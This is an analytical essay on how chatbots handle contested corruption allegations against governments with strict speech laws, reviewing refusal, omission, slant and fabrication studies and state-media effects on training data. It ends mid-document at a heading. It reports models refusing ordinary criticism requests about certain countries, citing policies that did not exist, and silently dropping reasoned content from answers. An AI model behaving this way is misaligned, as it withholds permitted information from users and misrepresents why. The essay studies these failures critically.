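# How Chatbots Should Summarize Contested Allegations Against Governments in Restrictive Jurisdictions

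## The problem and the terms it needs

A chatbot answers questions in ordinary language using a language model, a program that has learned to write from very large amounts of text. Many people now use chatbots where they once used a search engine or a newspaper, and some of their questions concern wrongdoing by governments, such as whether a minister stole public money or who was to blame for a dam collapse. Often the chatbot has to respond even though nobody has settled the matter. The official denies the allegation, the courts have not ruled or few people trust their rulings, and local reporters risk prosecution if they investigate.

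That answer should meet four demands. It should be accurate, including about how little anyone may know. It should be fair to the accused, who may be innocent. It should comply with the law that binds the provider, the company that builds or runs the chatbot's model. And it should treat countries equally, so that similar accusations against ministers in different countries get the same standards of evidence, tone and willingness to answer. This last demand is called even-handedness, and it also applies to the two sides of a dispute.

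Any two of these demands can conflict, though few people would object to any one of them. The conflicts are easiest to see in a specific case.

### The flood-barrier case

The following case and the country in it are invented. A ministry awards a 240 million dollar contract for a flood barrier to a firm owned by the minister's brother-in-law. A newsroom abroad publishes leaked invoices that show 60 million dollars going to a shell company, which has no real business and can hide who receives money. The minister denies wrongdoing. The anti-corruption office closes its file after three weeks without giving reasons. Prosecutors charge a local editor with insulting the state. The barrier fails and 41 people die. A user then asks a chatbot whether the minister stole the flood-barrier money.

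An accurate answer mentions the invoices, because they are the main evidence. But they may be forged or record a legitimate subcontract, and if the minister is innocent, a chatbot harms him or her each time it repeats them. So accuracy can conflict with fairness to the accused. It can also conflict with the law, since a correct summary of the invoices may be an offence in a country that punishes insults to the state. And it can conflict with equal treatment, because evidence differs between countries. One scandal may have produced a public trial with hundreds of exhibits and another a single leak, and a chatbot that described both with the same confidence would look even-handed while misdescribing at least one. A related mistake within a single dispute is false balance, which means giving two accounts equal weight when the evidence for them is unequal.

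Fairness and the law can conflict, even though both can protect a reputation. The flood-barrier case has two accused people, one of whom is the editor. Fairness to the editor means giving the editor's side, but prosecutors who treat the editor's words as an insult may take the same view of a chatbot that repeats them.

Fairness conflicts with equal treatment in a less obvious way. Suppose a chatbot describes accusations in every country as open until an independent body has settled them. In a country with trusted courts, an innocent minister can hope to be cleared. In the invented country, there may be no body whose verdict an outsider would believe, so an innocent minister could remain under suspicion indefinitely. Following the law can also conflict with equal treatment. If a provider applied every country's speech law worldwide, its chatbot would write more gently about ministers protected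 by insult laws than about other ministers. If it applied each law only inside its own country, two users could ask the same question about the same minister and get different answers.

Using an invented country keeps readers' existing loyalties from affecting their judgment, but it limits what the example can test. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave language models the same political requests set in China, in a foreign country or in a fictional place. Models from Chinese developers refused substantially more often when the setting was China. Requests like these, identical except for one feature such as the country named, are called paired prompts, and they are the basic tool for checking equal treatment. The result suggests that the flood-barrier case is useful for working out what an answer should contain but is a poor test of any actual chatbot,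 because a model that refuses requests about one real government may answer them about a fictional one.

### Contested allegations and restrictive jurisdictions

A contested allegation is a specific claim of wrongdoing that its subject denies and that no independent body has settled. "The government is corrupt" does not qualify because it does not specify an act. An offence also does not qualify if the accused has admitted it or an independent court has ruled on it, even if supporters still dispute it. In the flood-barrier case, the contract, the family tie and the 41 deaths are facts. The claim that the minister stole money is a contested allegation. The claim that the loss of this money made the barrier fail is separate, and it could be false even if the theft were real. The anti-corruption office has not settled either claim, because it gave no reasons that an outsider could check and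 nothing in the case shows that it is independent of the ministry.

*Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026), the annual survey of online freedom from the US organisation Freedom House, describes a real case that is messier. In May 2026, authorities in the Mexican state of San Luis Potosí detained two online journalists, apparently for covering a video in which a local gang called the governor corrupt. The governor said AI had produced the video. The authorities relied on a new law against AI impersonation and disinformation, which had an exception for journalism. The accuser is a criminal gang, the only public evidence mentioned is a video of disputed origin, and the arrests look like an abuse of the law, but none of this establishes whether the governor is corrupt.

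A restrictive jurisdiction is a country that has laws punishing criticism of the authorities and enforces them. A permissive jurisdiction has no such laws or does not enforce them. These definitions come from *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. The Board used the distinction in an experiment in which ten models refused more often to write political criticism when the target governed a restrictive jurisdiction. Classifying countries by their laws alone would have been little use, because defamation is a crime in 160 countries, by a UNESCO count that the Board cites, and in many places the authorities do not enforce such laws. Considering enforcement as well let the Board class Thailand as restrictive and the United Kingdom as permissive, although both are monarchies.

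Enforcement is harder to establish than the existence of a law. The Oversight Board drew on United Nations reports and used several Freedom House scores as a rough threshold. Three of them come from the survey of online freedom, and Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2024 Methodology Questions* (2024) set out what they measure:

| Indicator | What the assessor asks | Points, out of 100 for the whole survey |
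| --- | --- | --- |
| C1 | Do the laws fail to protect free expression, and do the courts lack independence? | 0–6 |
| C2 | Do laws attach criminal penalties or civil liability to online activity? | 0–4 |
| C3 | Do the authorities actually penalize people for it? | 0–6 |

C2 corresponds to the existence of the laws and C3 to their enforcement. Another reason C1 matters is that independent courts are among the few bodies that can settle an allegation, so one would expect a country that does badly on C1 to have both speech prosecutions and accusations that stay open for years.

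"Restrictive" is a narrow label. The Oversight Board put Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey in the restrictive group and Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States in the permissive group, but warned that the sorting was not an overall verdict on freedom of expression. The warning matters for the United States, where Vesteinsson reports that federal authorities prosecuted online journalists who had covered protests in Minnesota, and that police in Tennessee jailed a man for 37 days over a Facebook meme. A change of government also doesn't end restrictions at once. Bangladesh made the survey's largest gain for the second year running after a mass uprising removed its prime minister, yet in May 2026 more than 280 journalists there faced politicized charges.

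More important for a chatbot, the label describes a country's speech law and cannot show that any allegation is true. Laws against insulting the state apply to false accusations as well as true ones, and a government may prosecute editors out of vanity or habit, so a prosecution doesn't mean the government has something to hide. Enforcement does make the press's silence weaker evidence against an allegation. If no newspaper in a permissive jurisdiction had followed up the leaked invoices, that would be a mild reason to doubt them. In the invented country it is hardly a reason at all, because an editor there already faces a criminal charge.

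### Where an answer takes shape

A chatbot's answer can acquire faults at five layers. The first is pretraining, in which a model learns from very large amounts of text. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched the Chinese-language part of an open training dataset for state-coordinated media, which is news text that a government has scripted or selected, whichever outlet carries it. They found matches in 1.64% of the documents, about 41 times as many documents as came from Chinese-language Wikipedia. This did not require any government to give a provider an order. The second layer is post-training, the later training that shapes how the model behaves and what it declines. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, asked models which of two countries had acted more justifiably in a dispute. Before post-training,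 Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral about China; afterwards it favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1. The third is the provider's standing instructions, text that the model receives before every conversation. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI's chatbot Grok for a time had an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation, which an employee had added without asking anyone. The fourth is retrieval, in which the system fetches documents for the model to draw on when a user asks a question, along with any slant they have. In an experiment on territorial disputes by Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, retrieving a country's state media moved the model's answers toward that country's claims. The fifth is output filters, separate software that can block what the model has written. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and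 colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, found such filters in five Chinese chatbots, along with others that act earlier, on the user's question or during the search.

The layer matters because it determines which chatbots a restriction affects. Liu and colleagues point out that a restriction in the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, is present in every copy of the model, while a restriction in the provider's own service applies only to that service. A newspaper that built a chatbot on a downloaded model would inherit the effects of training but not the original provider's filters, and could then add its own restrictions. Adapting a chatbot to one country's language, law and norms is called localization, and a provider can do it at any of the five layers.

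It is hard to tell from outside which layer caused a given answer, and asking the chatbot does not help. The Oversight Board saw models cite a general policy against criticizing named leaders and then write the requested criticism of other named leaders. Researchers with access to the weights do not fully agree. Bladon and Bent conclude that geopolitical bias originates in post-training, whereas Waight and colleagues made a model more favourable to China's government by giving it extra pretraining on scripted news. Both results can hold, because Bladon and Bent tested choices between two countries, while Waight and colleagues asked about a single government. Bladon and Bent also allow that a model fresh from pretraining may have leanings that their multiple-choice test does not detect. Both stages probably contribute, but neither study measures how much each does.

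### Four ways an answer can fail

A bad answer to the flood-barrier question, whatever its origin, usually has one or more of four faults. To describe slant, we also need the term "valence", which means how favourable an answer is to the government it describes.

| Failure | What goes wrong | An example from the flood-barrier case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal | The answer declines the request, openly or by dodging it | A paragraph on how engineers design flood barriers |
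| Omission | The answer responds but leaves out a material fact | The contract, the denial and the closed file, with no mention of the invoices |
| Slant | The facts are there, but the valence is higher or lower than the evidence supports | "A thorough three-week inquiry", or "the disgraced minister" |
| Fabrication | The answer states something that the model has made up | "A court acquitted the minister" |

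Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* gives real examples from a set of 145 questions about Chinese politics. Asked about internet censorship, one Chinese model omitted the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites, and wrote that the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law". Another answer called Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, a Japanese scientist. A reply about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng is harder to classify. It stated that no official information in China identified him as a democracy activist. That may be correct about official records, but the reply treats those records as the test of what is true, which makes it closer to slant than to fabrication. The equivalent in the flood-barrier case would be "no official finding shows that the minister did anything wrong",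 which is true but badly misleads anyone who reads it alone.

A model can do well on one of these failures and badly on another. In Pan and Xu's Chinese-language tests, the 2023 model BaiChuan refused about 60% of the prompts, and about 8% of its responses were completely inaccurate. DeepSeek, which they tested in 2025, refused about 36%, and about 22% of its responses were completely inaccurate. Ranking the two by refusals alone would favor DeepSeek and miss its higher rate of inaccuracy, which is more likely than refusal to leave a user believing something false.

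Refusal is also hard to define. The Oversight Board asked some yes-or-no questions and counted an answer as a refusal if it only presented both sides about equally. That rule made sense for its experiment, but it would penalize good answers to the flood-barrier question, because nobody outside the affair can honestly say yes or no. The user needs an answer that sets out the invoices, the denial and the unexplained closing of the file, and saying only that opinions differ evades the question.

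Omission is probably the hardest of the four to notice. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of DeepSeek, compared the reasoning the model wrote before answering with the answer itself. The model rarely refused openly, but its answers left out material from its reasoning, most noticeably when the prompt mentioned the Chinese government or contained a call to mobilize. A user who reads only the answer can't tell that anything is missing. Omissions are also hard to detect automatically. Researchers often rely on a model judge, a language model that grades other models' answers. The Oversight Board found that its judges agreed with human reviewers 97% of the time on whether an answer was a refusal, which it attributed partly to refusals being easy to recognize. To catch an omission, a judge also needs a list of the facts the answer should contain, and for a contested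 allegation somebody has to decide which facts to list.

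## Deciding whether to answer

A chatbot that receives the flood-barrier question can answer or decline. Providers publish little about how their models make this choice, so outsiders have learned most of what they know by sending models large numbers of requests and counting the refusals. The counts differ a good deal, largely because the researchers asked for different things. Almost none asked for a factual summary of an accusation.

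### The Oversight Board's experiment

In March 2026 the Oversight Board sent seven types of request to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The requests covered four targets in each of ten jurisdictions, namely a high office, a named leader, a governing institution or ruling party, and the government as a whole. Two types asked for political criticism, one as a protest flyer and the other as a satirical limerick. Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion on whether the target had done a good job, whether the user should support it, and whether there were good reasons to join a protest against it. Of the last two, one asked the model to justify violence against the target and the other asked for a limerick about such violence. The researchers sent each request five times, for a total of 14,000, and obtained 13,524 responses. The rest failed for technical reasons.

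The researchers wrote in English from an internet address in Australia and accessed the models directly, through servers mostly in the United States, instead of using consumer chatbots. They turned off the hosting companies' additional safety filters and told every model to follow the user's instructions exactly. Nothing in this setup placed the user under Thai or Saudi law, although the flyer request mentioned a protest in the country concerned, which might suggest that the user was there.

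The models refused 14% of requests for flyers and poems about permissive jurisdictions and 34% of those about restrictive ones. After adjusting for differences among models, jurisdictions and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive jurisdictions. The confidence interval is wide, from 2.75 to 27.1, but lies entirely above 1, the value that would mean no difference. The models refused 41% of opinion requests in both groups of jurisdictions and more than 90% of violent requests in each. The gap therefore appeared when users asked for criticism, not across all requests about restrictive jurisdictions. Most models refused flyers more often than poems.

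The average also conceals large differences between models. The Board gives these figures for eight of the ten:

| Model | Flyers and poems refused, permissive jurisdictions | Flyers and poems refused, restrictive jurisdictions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
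| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |

Gemini 3 Flash refused nothing, while Gemini 3 Pro refused almost only when the target governed a restrictive jurisdiction. Google built both models, so a company-wide policy on such countries is unlikely to explain Gemini 3 Pro's refusals. GPT-5.2 refused nearly a quarter of requests whether or not the target governed a restrictive jurisdiction. A provider could treat all governments equally by declining every request, so equal treatment alone cannot settle whether a chatbot should answer.

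The models' willingness to write flyers against a leader only loosely matched whether the leader's country was classed as restrictive. Gemini 3 Pro wrote all five requested flyers against Turkey's President Erdoğan and none of the five against Cambodia's King Sihamoni, although the Board classed both countries as restrictive. Llama 4 Maverick also wrote every flyer against Erdoğan but refused every one against Xi Jinping, Sihamoni and the Thai king. Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning mentioned lèse-majesté laws, which punish insults to royalty, in nearly all the requests about the Thai and Cambodian monarchs. The models may have been responding more to a few well-known taboos than to speech law itself.

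Of the ten jurisdictions, Taiwan fits its label worst. It is permissive, but it had the fifth-highest refusal rate, above one of the restrictive countries. Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5% of the flyers and poems about Taiwan, compared with 47.5% for the other four permissive jurisdictions. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% for Taiwan and 7.5% for the other four. The figures for the Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT models are best set aside because the row labels in the Board's Taiwan table contradict its text. Taiwan's own speech laws are very unlikely to be the cause. The models may have learned to treat anything related to the dispute with China as sensitive, but the Board did not test that.

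Claude Sonnet 4 was among the models that cited a general policy and then broke it. It declined four of five flyers against Erdoğan, once explaining, "This applies to any political figure, regardless of country." But it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. As far as the Board could tell, the rules the models cited did not exist. A user who believed such an explanation would think the provider had a uniform policy, when the refusal depended on which country's leader the user had named.

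Models refused the opinion requests about permissive and restrictive governments at equal rates, but their answers differed. They were more likely to recommend supporting permissive governments, and more likely to answer that there were no good reasons to protest against restrictive ones. Of the 232 responses giving that answer about restrictive governments, 57% mentioned "risk" in their rationale, compared with 12% of those giving it about permissive governments. The question was whether any good reasons to protest existed, and a risk of arrest is a reason against joining a protest but doesn't cancel the reasons in favour. A chatbot could make the same mistake on the flood-barrier question if the danger of discussing the theft led it to treat the theft as less likely to have happened. Whenever the two DeepSeek models gave an opinion on protesting against a Chinese target, they advised against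 it, and all 60 of DeepSeek-V3's opinions about China were favourable.

It is unclear how much of this applies to summaries, because a flyer is advocacy, and a model that refuses to write one may still be willing to set out the facts. When Claude Opus 4 declined to write a flyer against the Chinese government, for example, it offered to discuss governance "in an educational context" instead. The experiment also compared just five restrictive countries with five others. The Board picked them by hand, and they differ in many ways besides their speech laws. Freedom House rates all five restrictive countries "not free" overall, so the experiment can't separate the effect of insult laws from the effect of authoritarian rule, or from the effect of what the training data contain about such governments.

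The experiment also cannot identify a cause. *An Export We Don't Want*, a short account by Suzor, one of the Board members who led the research, suggests that inadequate checking by companies could explain many of the effects without any deliberate censorship. Providers have since replaced these models, so the table is better evidence that such gaps occur than of how any current product behaves.

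### Requests that come closer to a summary

Pan and Xu asked for information, so their test is closer to the flood-barrier case. They drew their 145 questions from events that China had censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. They put each question to nine models, mostly in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, the models from outside China refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time, while the Chinese models refused between 10% (ChatGLM) and 60% (BaiChuan), with Ernie Bot at 32%. The gap shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, which is evidence against the idea that the Chinese models refused more simply because they were weaker. The language of the question didn't explain the gap either, since switching to English changed each model's refusal rate by much less than the difference between the two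 groups.

Pan and Xu's figures probably undercount refusals, because they counted a response as a refusal only if it was short and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot", so a long evasion would have counted as an answer. They also found that DeepSeek declined to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, which no reasonable policy would have intended. They suspect that nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong triggered the refusal.

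Liu and colleagues varied the task as well as the country. They wrote 216 requests about lawful, peaceful political activity on 18 policy topics, such as pensions and voter identification. Half of the requests asked for help organizing other people, for example in a petition drive or a strike. The other half asked for research or writing that the user would do alone. The requests also varied in whether they supported or opposed the government. Four models came from Chinese developers and four from American ones, and the refusal rates in English were as follows:

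| Type of request | Models from Chinese developers | Models from US developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Set in China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| Set in a foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| Set in a fictional place | 28.5% | 0.3% |
| Organizing others | 59.7% | 15.0% |
| Working alone | 32.6% | 0.5% |

Both groups of models refused more often when a request concerned China and when it involved organizing people. The Chinese developers' models refused 54% of requests to organize support for the government, compared with 42% of requests from users working alone to criticize it. They could also distinguish the two kinds of task. When Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify the requests instead of fulfilling them, three of the four did so without refusing, and they recognized criticism by a lone user as non-mobilizing about 95% of the time.

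The last row of the table is the most relevant to summaries. Even if every refusal in that row by an American developer's model concerned China, those models would have declined only about 1.5% of the solitary tasks set in China. That is encouraging for someone who wants a plain account of the flood-barrier affair, but it is limited evidence, because the tasks concerned public policies and none was about a named official accused of a crime.

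A low refusal rate may be weak evidence that a model answers the question. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 topics from an archive of censored articles. Only 12 topics (1.9%) produced an error or a blank reply. In another 72 cases (about 11%), the model reasoned about the topic but gave an answer containing none of its keywords. This happened more with specific events, the usual subject of contested allegations, than with general issues. The researchers also reconstructed the answers that the model's reasoning should have led to. For specific events, the words most often missing from the actual answers included "fact" and "transparency". The 20 comparison topics were unrelated to Chinese politics, so the audit is weaker evidence about the effect of the country than paired prompts would be.

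The audit reported far fewer refusals than Pan and Xu, who found that DeepSeek refused about 36% of their questions. Much of the gap probably comes from different definitions. The audit counted only errors and blank replies as hard refusals, so it would have put a polite apology that followed visible reasoning among its 72 off-topic answers. Hard refusals and off-topic answers together still come to only 13%. Differences in subject matter could explain the rest of the gap, since the archive includes broad social and economic topics, while Pan and Xu concentrated on dissidents, protests and other matters that the Chinese government is known to suppress.

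Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, concluded that refusals do not differ across countries, but their results show some differences. They tested seven models, released between 2023 and January 2025, on 3,600 politically sensitive prompts. Half came from posts that X had removed or that governments had asked it to withhold. The other half came from prompts about China that a language model had rewritten to fit other countries. The models complied most with requests about the United States and France and refused requests about China and Russia most, and a footnote describes the country comparisons as statistically significant. The researchers seem to mean that a model that refuses often for one country refuses often for the others, which can be true even if refusal rates differ between countries. Their method may also have obscured some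 of the differences, because a rewritten prompt can differ from the original in more than the country's name.

Many of the prompts Yadav and colleagues used were loaded, such as one that asked for evidence that Erdoğan had lied. When they replaced each prompt with a neutral one that asked only whether the model could answer questions about the same topics, refusals fell from 37% to 7% for GPT-4o and from 32% to 1% for Llama 3.3 70B. Agreeing to answer is easier than answering, so the drop exaggerates the effect of neutral wording. Still, it suggests that many of the original refusals were reactions to what the prompt demanded rather than to its subject.

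Most of the disagreement among these studies therefore comes from the task. Models refuse more often when the output would help people act together than when the user wants to know something. Findings about "Chinese models" or "chatbots" also depend heavily on which ones a researcher tests. In a separate comparison of harmful requests, Liu and colleagues estimated that the difference between Chinese and American developers' models was 18 percentage points larger for political requests than for others. The estimate fell to about minus 1 when they left out two of the American models.

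The same caution applies to rankings. The Future of Free Speech (2025), a think tank at Vanderbilt University, scored eight models on what it calls free-speech culture. Grok 4 came first with 65% of the available points, followed by GPT-5 with 60%. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 all scored close to 58%. Mistral Medium 3.1 scored 46%, DeepSeek-V3.1 32% and Alibaba's Qwen3 22%. But only 16 of the 66 points came from test prompts. The rest were for things like published policies, openness about training and support for many languages. On the prompts alone, DeepSeek-V3.1 tied with GPT-5, and Mistral's model was among the best despite placing sixth overall. All the models except Qwen3 answered at least 73% of the prompts.

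Those prompts dealt with controversies such as reproductive rights and colonial legacies. A model that argues freely about colonialism might still refuse to discuss a minister's brother-in-law, and the willingness score does not measure accuracy. Every model except DeepSeek's was more willing to write abstract arguments than social media posts, a finding that does match the other studies.

### The case for declining

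Several models cited danger to people as a reason for refusing. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, declined to write a flyer against the Saudi government partly because the flyer might put people associated with it at risk. This danger is real. In the flood-barrier case, prosecutors could treat an ordinary user who reposts a summary of the invoices the way they treated the editor.

Refusing does little to reduce that danger, however, because the user has already typed a question that links the minister to a theft, and anyone who searches the user's phone can read it. Users who live under such laws may also understand them better than the chatbot does, but they may not have considered how forwarding or publishing the answer changes the risk. A warning can tell them that and leave the decision to them. But if a user says that the police are about to inspect the phone, advice about the conversation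 itself may be more useful than a longer record of the accusations. None of the studies above measured whether an answer had ever harmed anyone, so estimates of this danger are guesses, including the estimate that it is usually small.

The risk of fabrication is a better reason for restraint, particularly when little has been published about an official. In Pan and Xu's Chinese-language tests, between 6% and 10% of the responses from non-Chinese models were completely inaccurate, although many of the questions concerned well-documented people and events. An obscure minister in a small country is a harder subject, and a model that lacks information may invent a plausible court case that defames or clears the minister without evidence.

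The record doesn't show that chatbots need to refuse often to be accurate, even on topics prone to such errors. ChatGLM refused only 10% of Pan and Xu's questions, yet about 8% of its responses were completely inaccurate, the same share as for BaiChuan, which refused six times as often. More importantly, the risk of fabrication depends on the chatbot's sources, not on which country the user names. A chatbot that finds no source for an accusation should say so and give no details, whether the accused minister governs in Chile or Cambodia. Refusals can also contain fabrications, as the nonexistent policies in the Board's experiment show.

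Providers also face legal risks. A minister may sue them for defamation, and a government may fine them or block their service. According to Pan and Xu, China goes further than most because its 2023 rules on generative AI prohibit content that harms "the nation's image" and require many providers to pass a security assessment before release. A provider under rules like these may have no lawful way to give a full answer.

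A law is a reason to decline only if it binds the provider. In the Board's experiment, requests went from an Australian address to servers mostly in the United States, and Gemini 3 Pro still refused to criticize the Thai king on the ground that it could not violate lèse-majesté laws. Those laws did not appear to apply to the user, and they probably required nothing of the provider in that setting. Legal risk also depends on wording, since reporting that a newsroom has published invoices is different from asserting that the minister is a thief. A chatbot can often respond to that risk by wording its answer more carefully. Where a legal restriction does apply, the Board wants providers to tell the user.

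### The case for answering

Refusals most hurt the users who know the least. Pan and Xu point out that politically informed users often ask sensitive questions to test a chatbot and learn little from the answers, whereas less informed users may be looking for basic facts. Someone who has just read that the flood barrier failed and wants to know why is in the second group. If the chatbot declines, that person will look elsewhere, and in a restrictive jurisdiction the easiest sources to find may be controlled by the government. Some refusals even direct users to official sources. When Liu and colleagues asked the Chinese model Kimi for help with a lawful petition, it gave a practical plan for a Canadian city but pointed users in Chinese cities toward officially approved channels.

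Declining also tends to favour ministers over their critics. Ministers whom local law already shields from their own newspapers would gain the same protection abroad. An innocent minister deserves some protection from rumour, but a refusal is a poor way to provide it. The question in the flood-barrier case mentions the accusation, so the user has already heard it. A refusal leaves that user with only the rumour, while a proper summary adds the denial and the fact that nobody has proved a theft.

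This argument is weaker when the user has not raised the accusation. Someone who asks only for the minister's date of birth does not need an account of the invoices. The argument also depends on the summary being accurate. A one-sided summary could do more harm than a refusal, either to the minister or to the public, depending on which side it favors.

### When to summarize, warn or decline

These arguments support answering more often than many of the tested models did, within limits. A chatbot should give a factual summary when the question concerns an official's use of public power or money and it can name a source for each claim it repeats. The first condition limits answers to public conduct because the reasons for answering concern holding officials to account, which would not justify repeating gossip about a minister's marriage. The second addresses the risk of fabrication. The same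 conditions apply whichever country the official governs.

A chatbot that should summarize an allegation does not necessarily have to judge whether it is true, even when the user asks for a yes or a no. The Future of Free Speech takes a similar view of disputed factual questions, such as whether COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory. It considers it reasonable to answer them with the most reliable information or the range of views available.

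The chatbot should include a warning with the summary if something in the conversation suggests that the user could face punishment, such as a mention of living in the invented country, planning a trip there, or wanting a text to post on a local forum. One or two sentences are enough. The warning should come first, so that the user can decide whether to read on, and be kept separate from the evidence. The chatbot should describe the law only as far as its sources support, or the warning may itself be fabricated.

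If nothing indicates where the user is, the chatbot should normally leave the warning out. Adding one to every answer about certain countries would discourage readers who face no risk, and it would treat those countries' ministers as a more dangerous subject than ministers elsewhere. Leaving it out means that some users in real danger will not be warned. A provider that finds this unacceptable could have the chatbot mention the risk in a short conditional sentence whenever a user asks for text to publish, whatever the country.

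Declining is right in a smaller set of cases, some of which call for declining only part of a request:

| Request | Response | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Did the minister steal the flood-barrier money?" | A summary without a verdict | The chatbot can name sources for the invoices and the denial, but nobody has settled the theft |
| The same question from a user who lives in the country and plans to post the answer | A short warning, then the same summary | Prosecutors may treat the post as an offence |
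| A question about a minister on whom the chatbot finds no source | A statement that it found nothing reliable | Any details would probably be invented |
| "Who leaked the invoices?" | No names and no guesses | A guess could endanger someone even if it is wrong |
| A news report saying that a court has convicted the minister | A refusal, with an offer of the summary | No court has ruled |
| The original question, where a law binding the provider forbids a truthful answer | An open refusal, limited to that country | The provider has no lawful alternative there |

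The last row is the least comfortable because a user in one country may get less information than a user in another. It also leaves open whether a provider should operate under such a law at all. But an open refusal at least lets the user know that something is missing, unlike a summary that silently leaves out the invoices.

A provider can check its chatbot with paired prompts that name different countries. If the chatbot's decision changes with the country, the provider should be able to point to a difference in the available sources, the user's exposure or the law that binds the provider. For the same user in Australia, Gemini 3 Pro wrote five flyers against King Charles and none against King Sihamoni. Both requests were for criticism and did not require the model to establish any facts, and Cambodian law did not appear to apply to the user, so none of those differences seems to justify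 the result.

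## Correcting for state-controlled media and the language of the question

A chatbot summarizing the flood-barrier affair gets its facts from pretraining and retrieval. The government can influence both without contacting the provider, because it controls much of what people in the country can publish about the affair.

### How control of the press reaches a model

A language model learns by predicting text, so it picks up whatever appears most often in its training data. Waight and colleagues argue that this gives governments two kinds of influence. State outlets flood the web with free articles in nearly identical wording, and censorship removes the reporting that would contradict them. Independent publishers, which need revenue, often put their work behind paywalls, and some, including the New York Times, are suing AI companies for using it without payment. Governments can have this influence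 without intending to. In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* (2026), the same researchers write that they have no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to influence models, although they expect future attempts.

To measure the supply of such text, Li and colleagues extracted 118 million state media articles from web crawls that developers use for pretraining. Their definition of state media includes editorially independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. Among the English state media pages, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, even as state media of both kinds fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of all English pages. The controlled share rose most steeply after late 2024, when publishers were opting out of web crawlers. The number of pages from independent outlets fell several-fold,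 while the number from controlled outlets changed much less. When an independent broadcaster blocks crawlers to protect its work, controlled outlets therefore make up a larger share of the state media that remains.

Smaller languages are more exposed to state media, which supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones, but only 0.2% of the Chinese ones. Controlled outlets accounted for about three-fifths of the state media pages in both Uyghur and Belarusian. Li and colleagues counted only pages on the outlets' own websites. Waight and colleagues looked for matching text on any site, and matched a larger share of Chinese training documents, 1.64%, to state-coordinated text. Only 12% of their matches came from a known government or news site, so a provider that blocked the web addresses of state media would miss most of the official text.

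Waight and colleagues expect the influence to be strongest when official text is plentiful and repetitive, and when the language is scarce in training data and spoken mainly in one country. The ministry has a good chance of shaping what a model learns about the flood barrier if the invented country has its own language, but less of one if its people speak Spanish, because the model also learns from Spanish-language newspapers in many other countries.

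### Tracing the effect in China

Waight and colleagues tested this account in six studies, five of them about China. The first, which produced the 1.64% figure, compared the training data with about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and about 199,000 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. Documents about soccer or the weather matched about as often as the average document. Documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions matched about 3% to 24% of the time, depending on the term. Official text therefore makes up far more of the training data about Chinese politics than the 1.64% average suggests.

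Companies do not publish the training data of their commercial models, so the second study tested what those models had memorized. The researchers gave each model the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of them nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the researchers' companion website, gives higher rates for newer models, but those models were also explicitly told to continue the text without comment, which may explain part of the rise.

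Only the third study changed the training data. The researchers further pretrained copies of Llama 2, an open model from Meta trained on very little Chinese, on scripted news, on other state-controlled news about similar topics, or on ordinary Chinese web pages. Every copy then received the same English post-training. When asked questions in Chinese about China's politics, a copy trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave answers more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two collections had a weaker effect. Asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model said it was, as did a copy trained on 64,000 web pages, but a copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democratic country.

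The experiment shows that scripted text can change a model's answers, but it may exaggerate the effect on commercial models. The articles came at the very end of Llama's pretraining, and later material probably influences a model more than earlier material.

The next two studies tested commercial models for the same effect. If official text has most influence in the language it was written in, answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers to the same question, one from a Chinese prompt and one from an English prompt, which were translated so that the assistants could not tell which was which. They judged the Chinese-prompted answer more favourable 75.3% of the time on questions about China and 52.8% of the time on other questions. When a model judged the answers instead, larger models had larger gaps. On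 questions about China, the Chinese-prompted answer was judged more favourable 88.2% of the time for Claude Opus and 68.8% for the smaller Claude Sonnet. The fifth study found the same pattern with questions that real users had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

These percentages measure how often one answer was more favourable, not how much more favourable it was. A consistent difference of one adjective could produce the same 75.3% as the regular omission of a major crime.

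### Other countries and newer models

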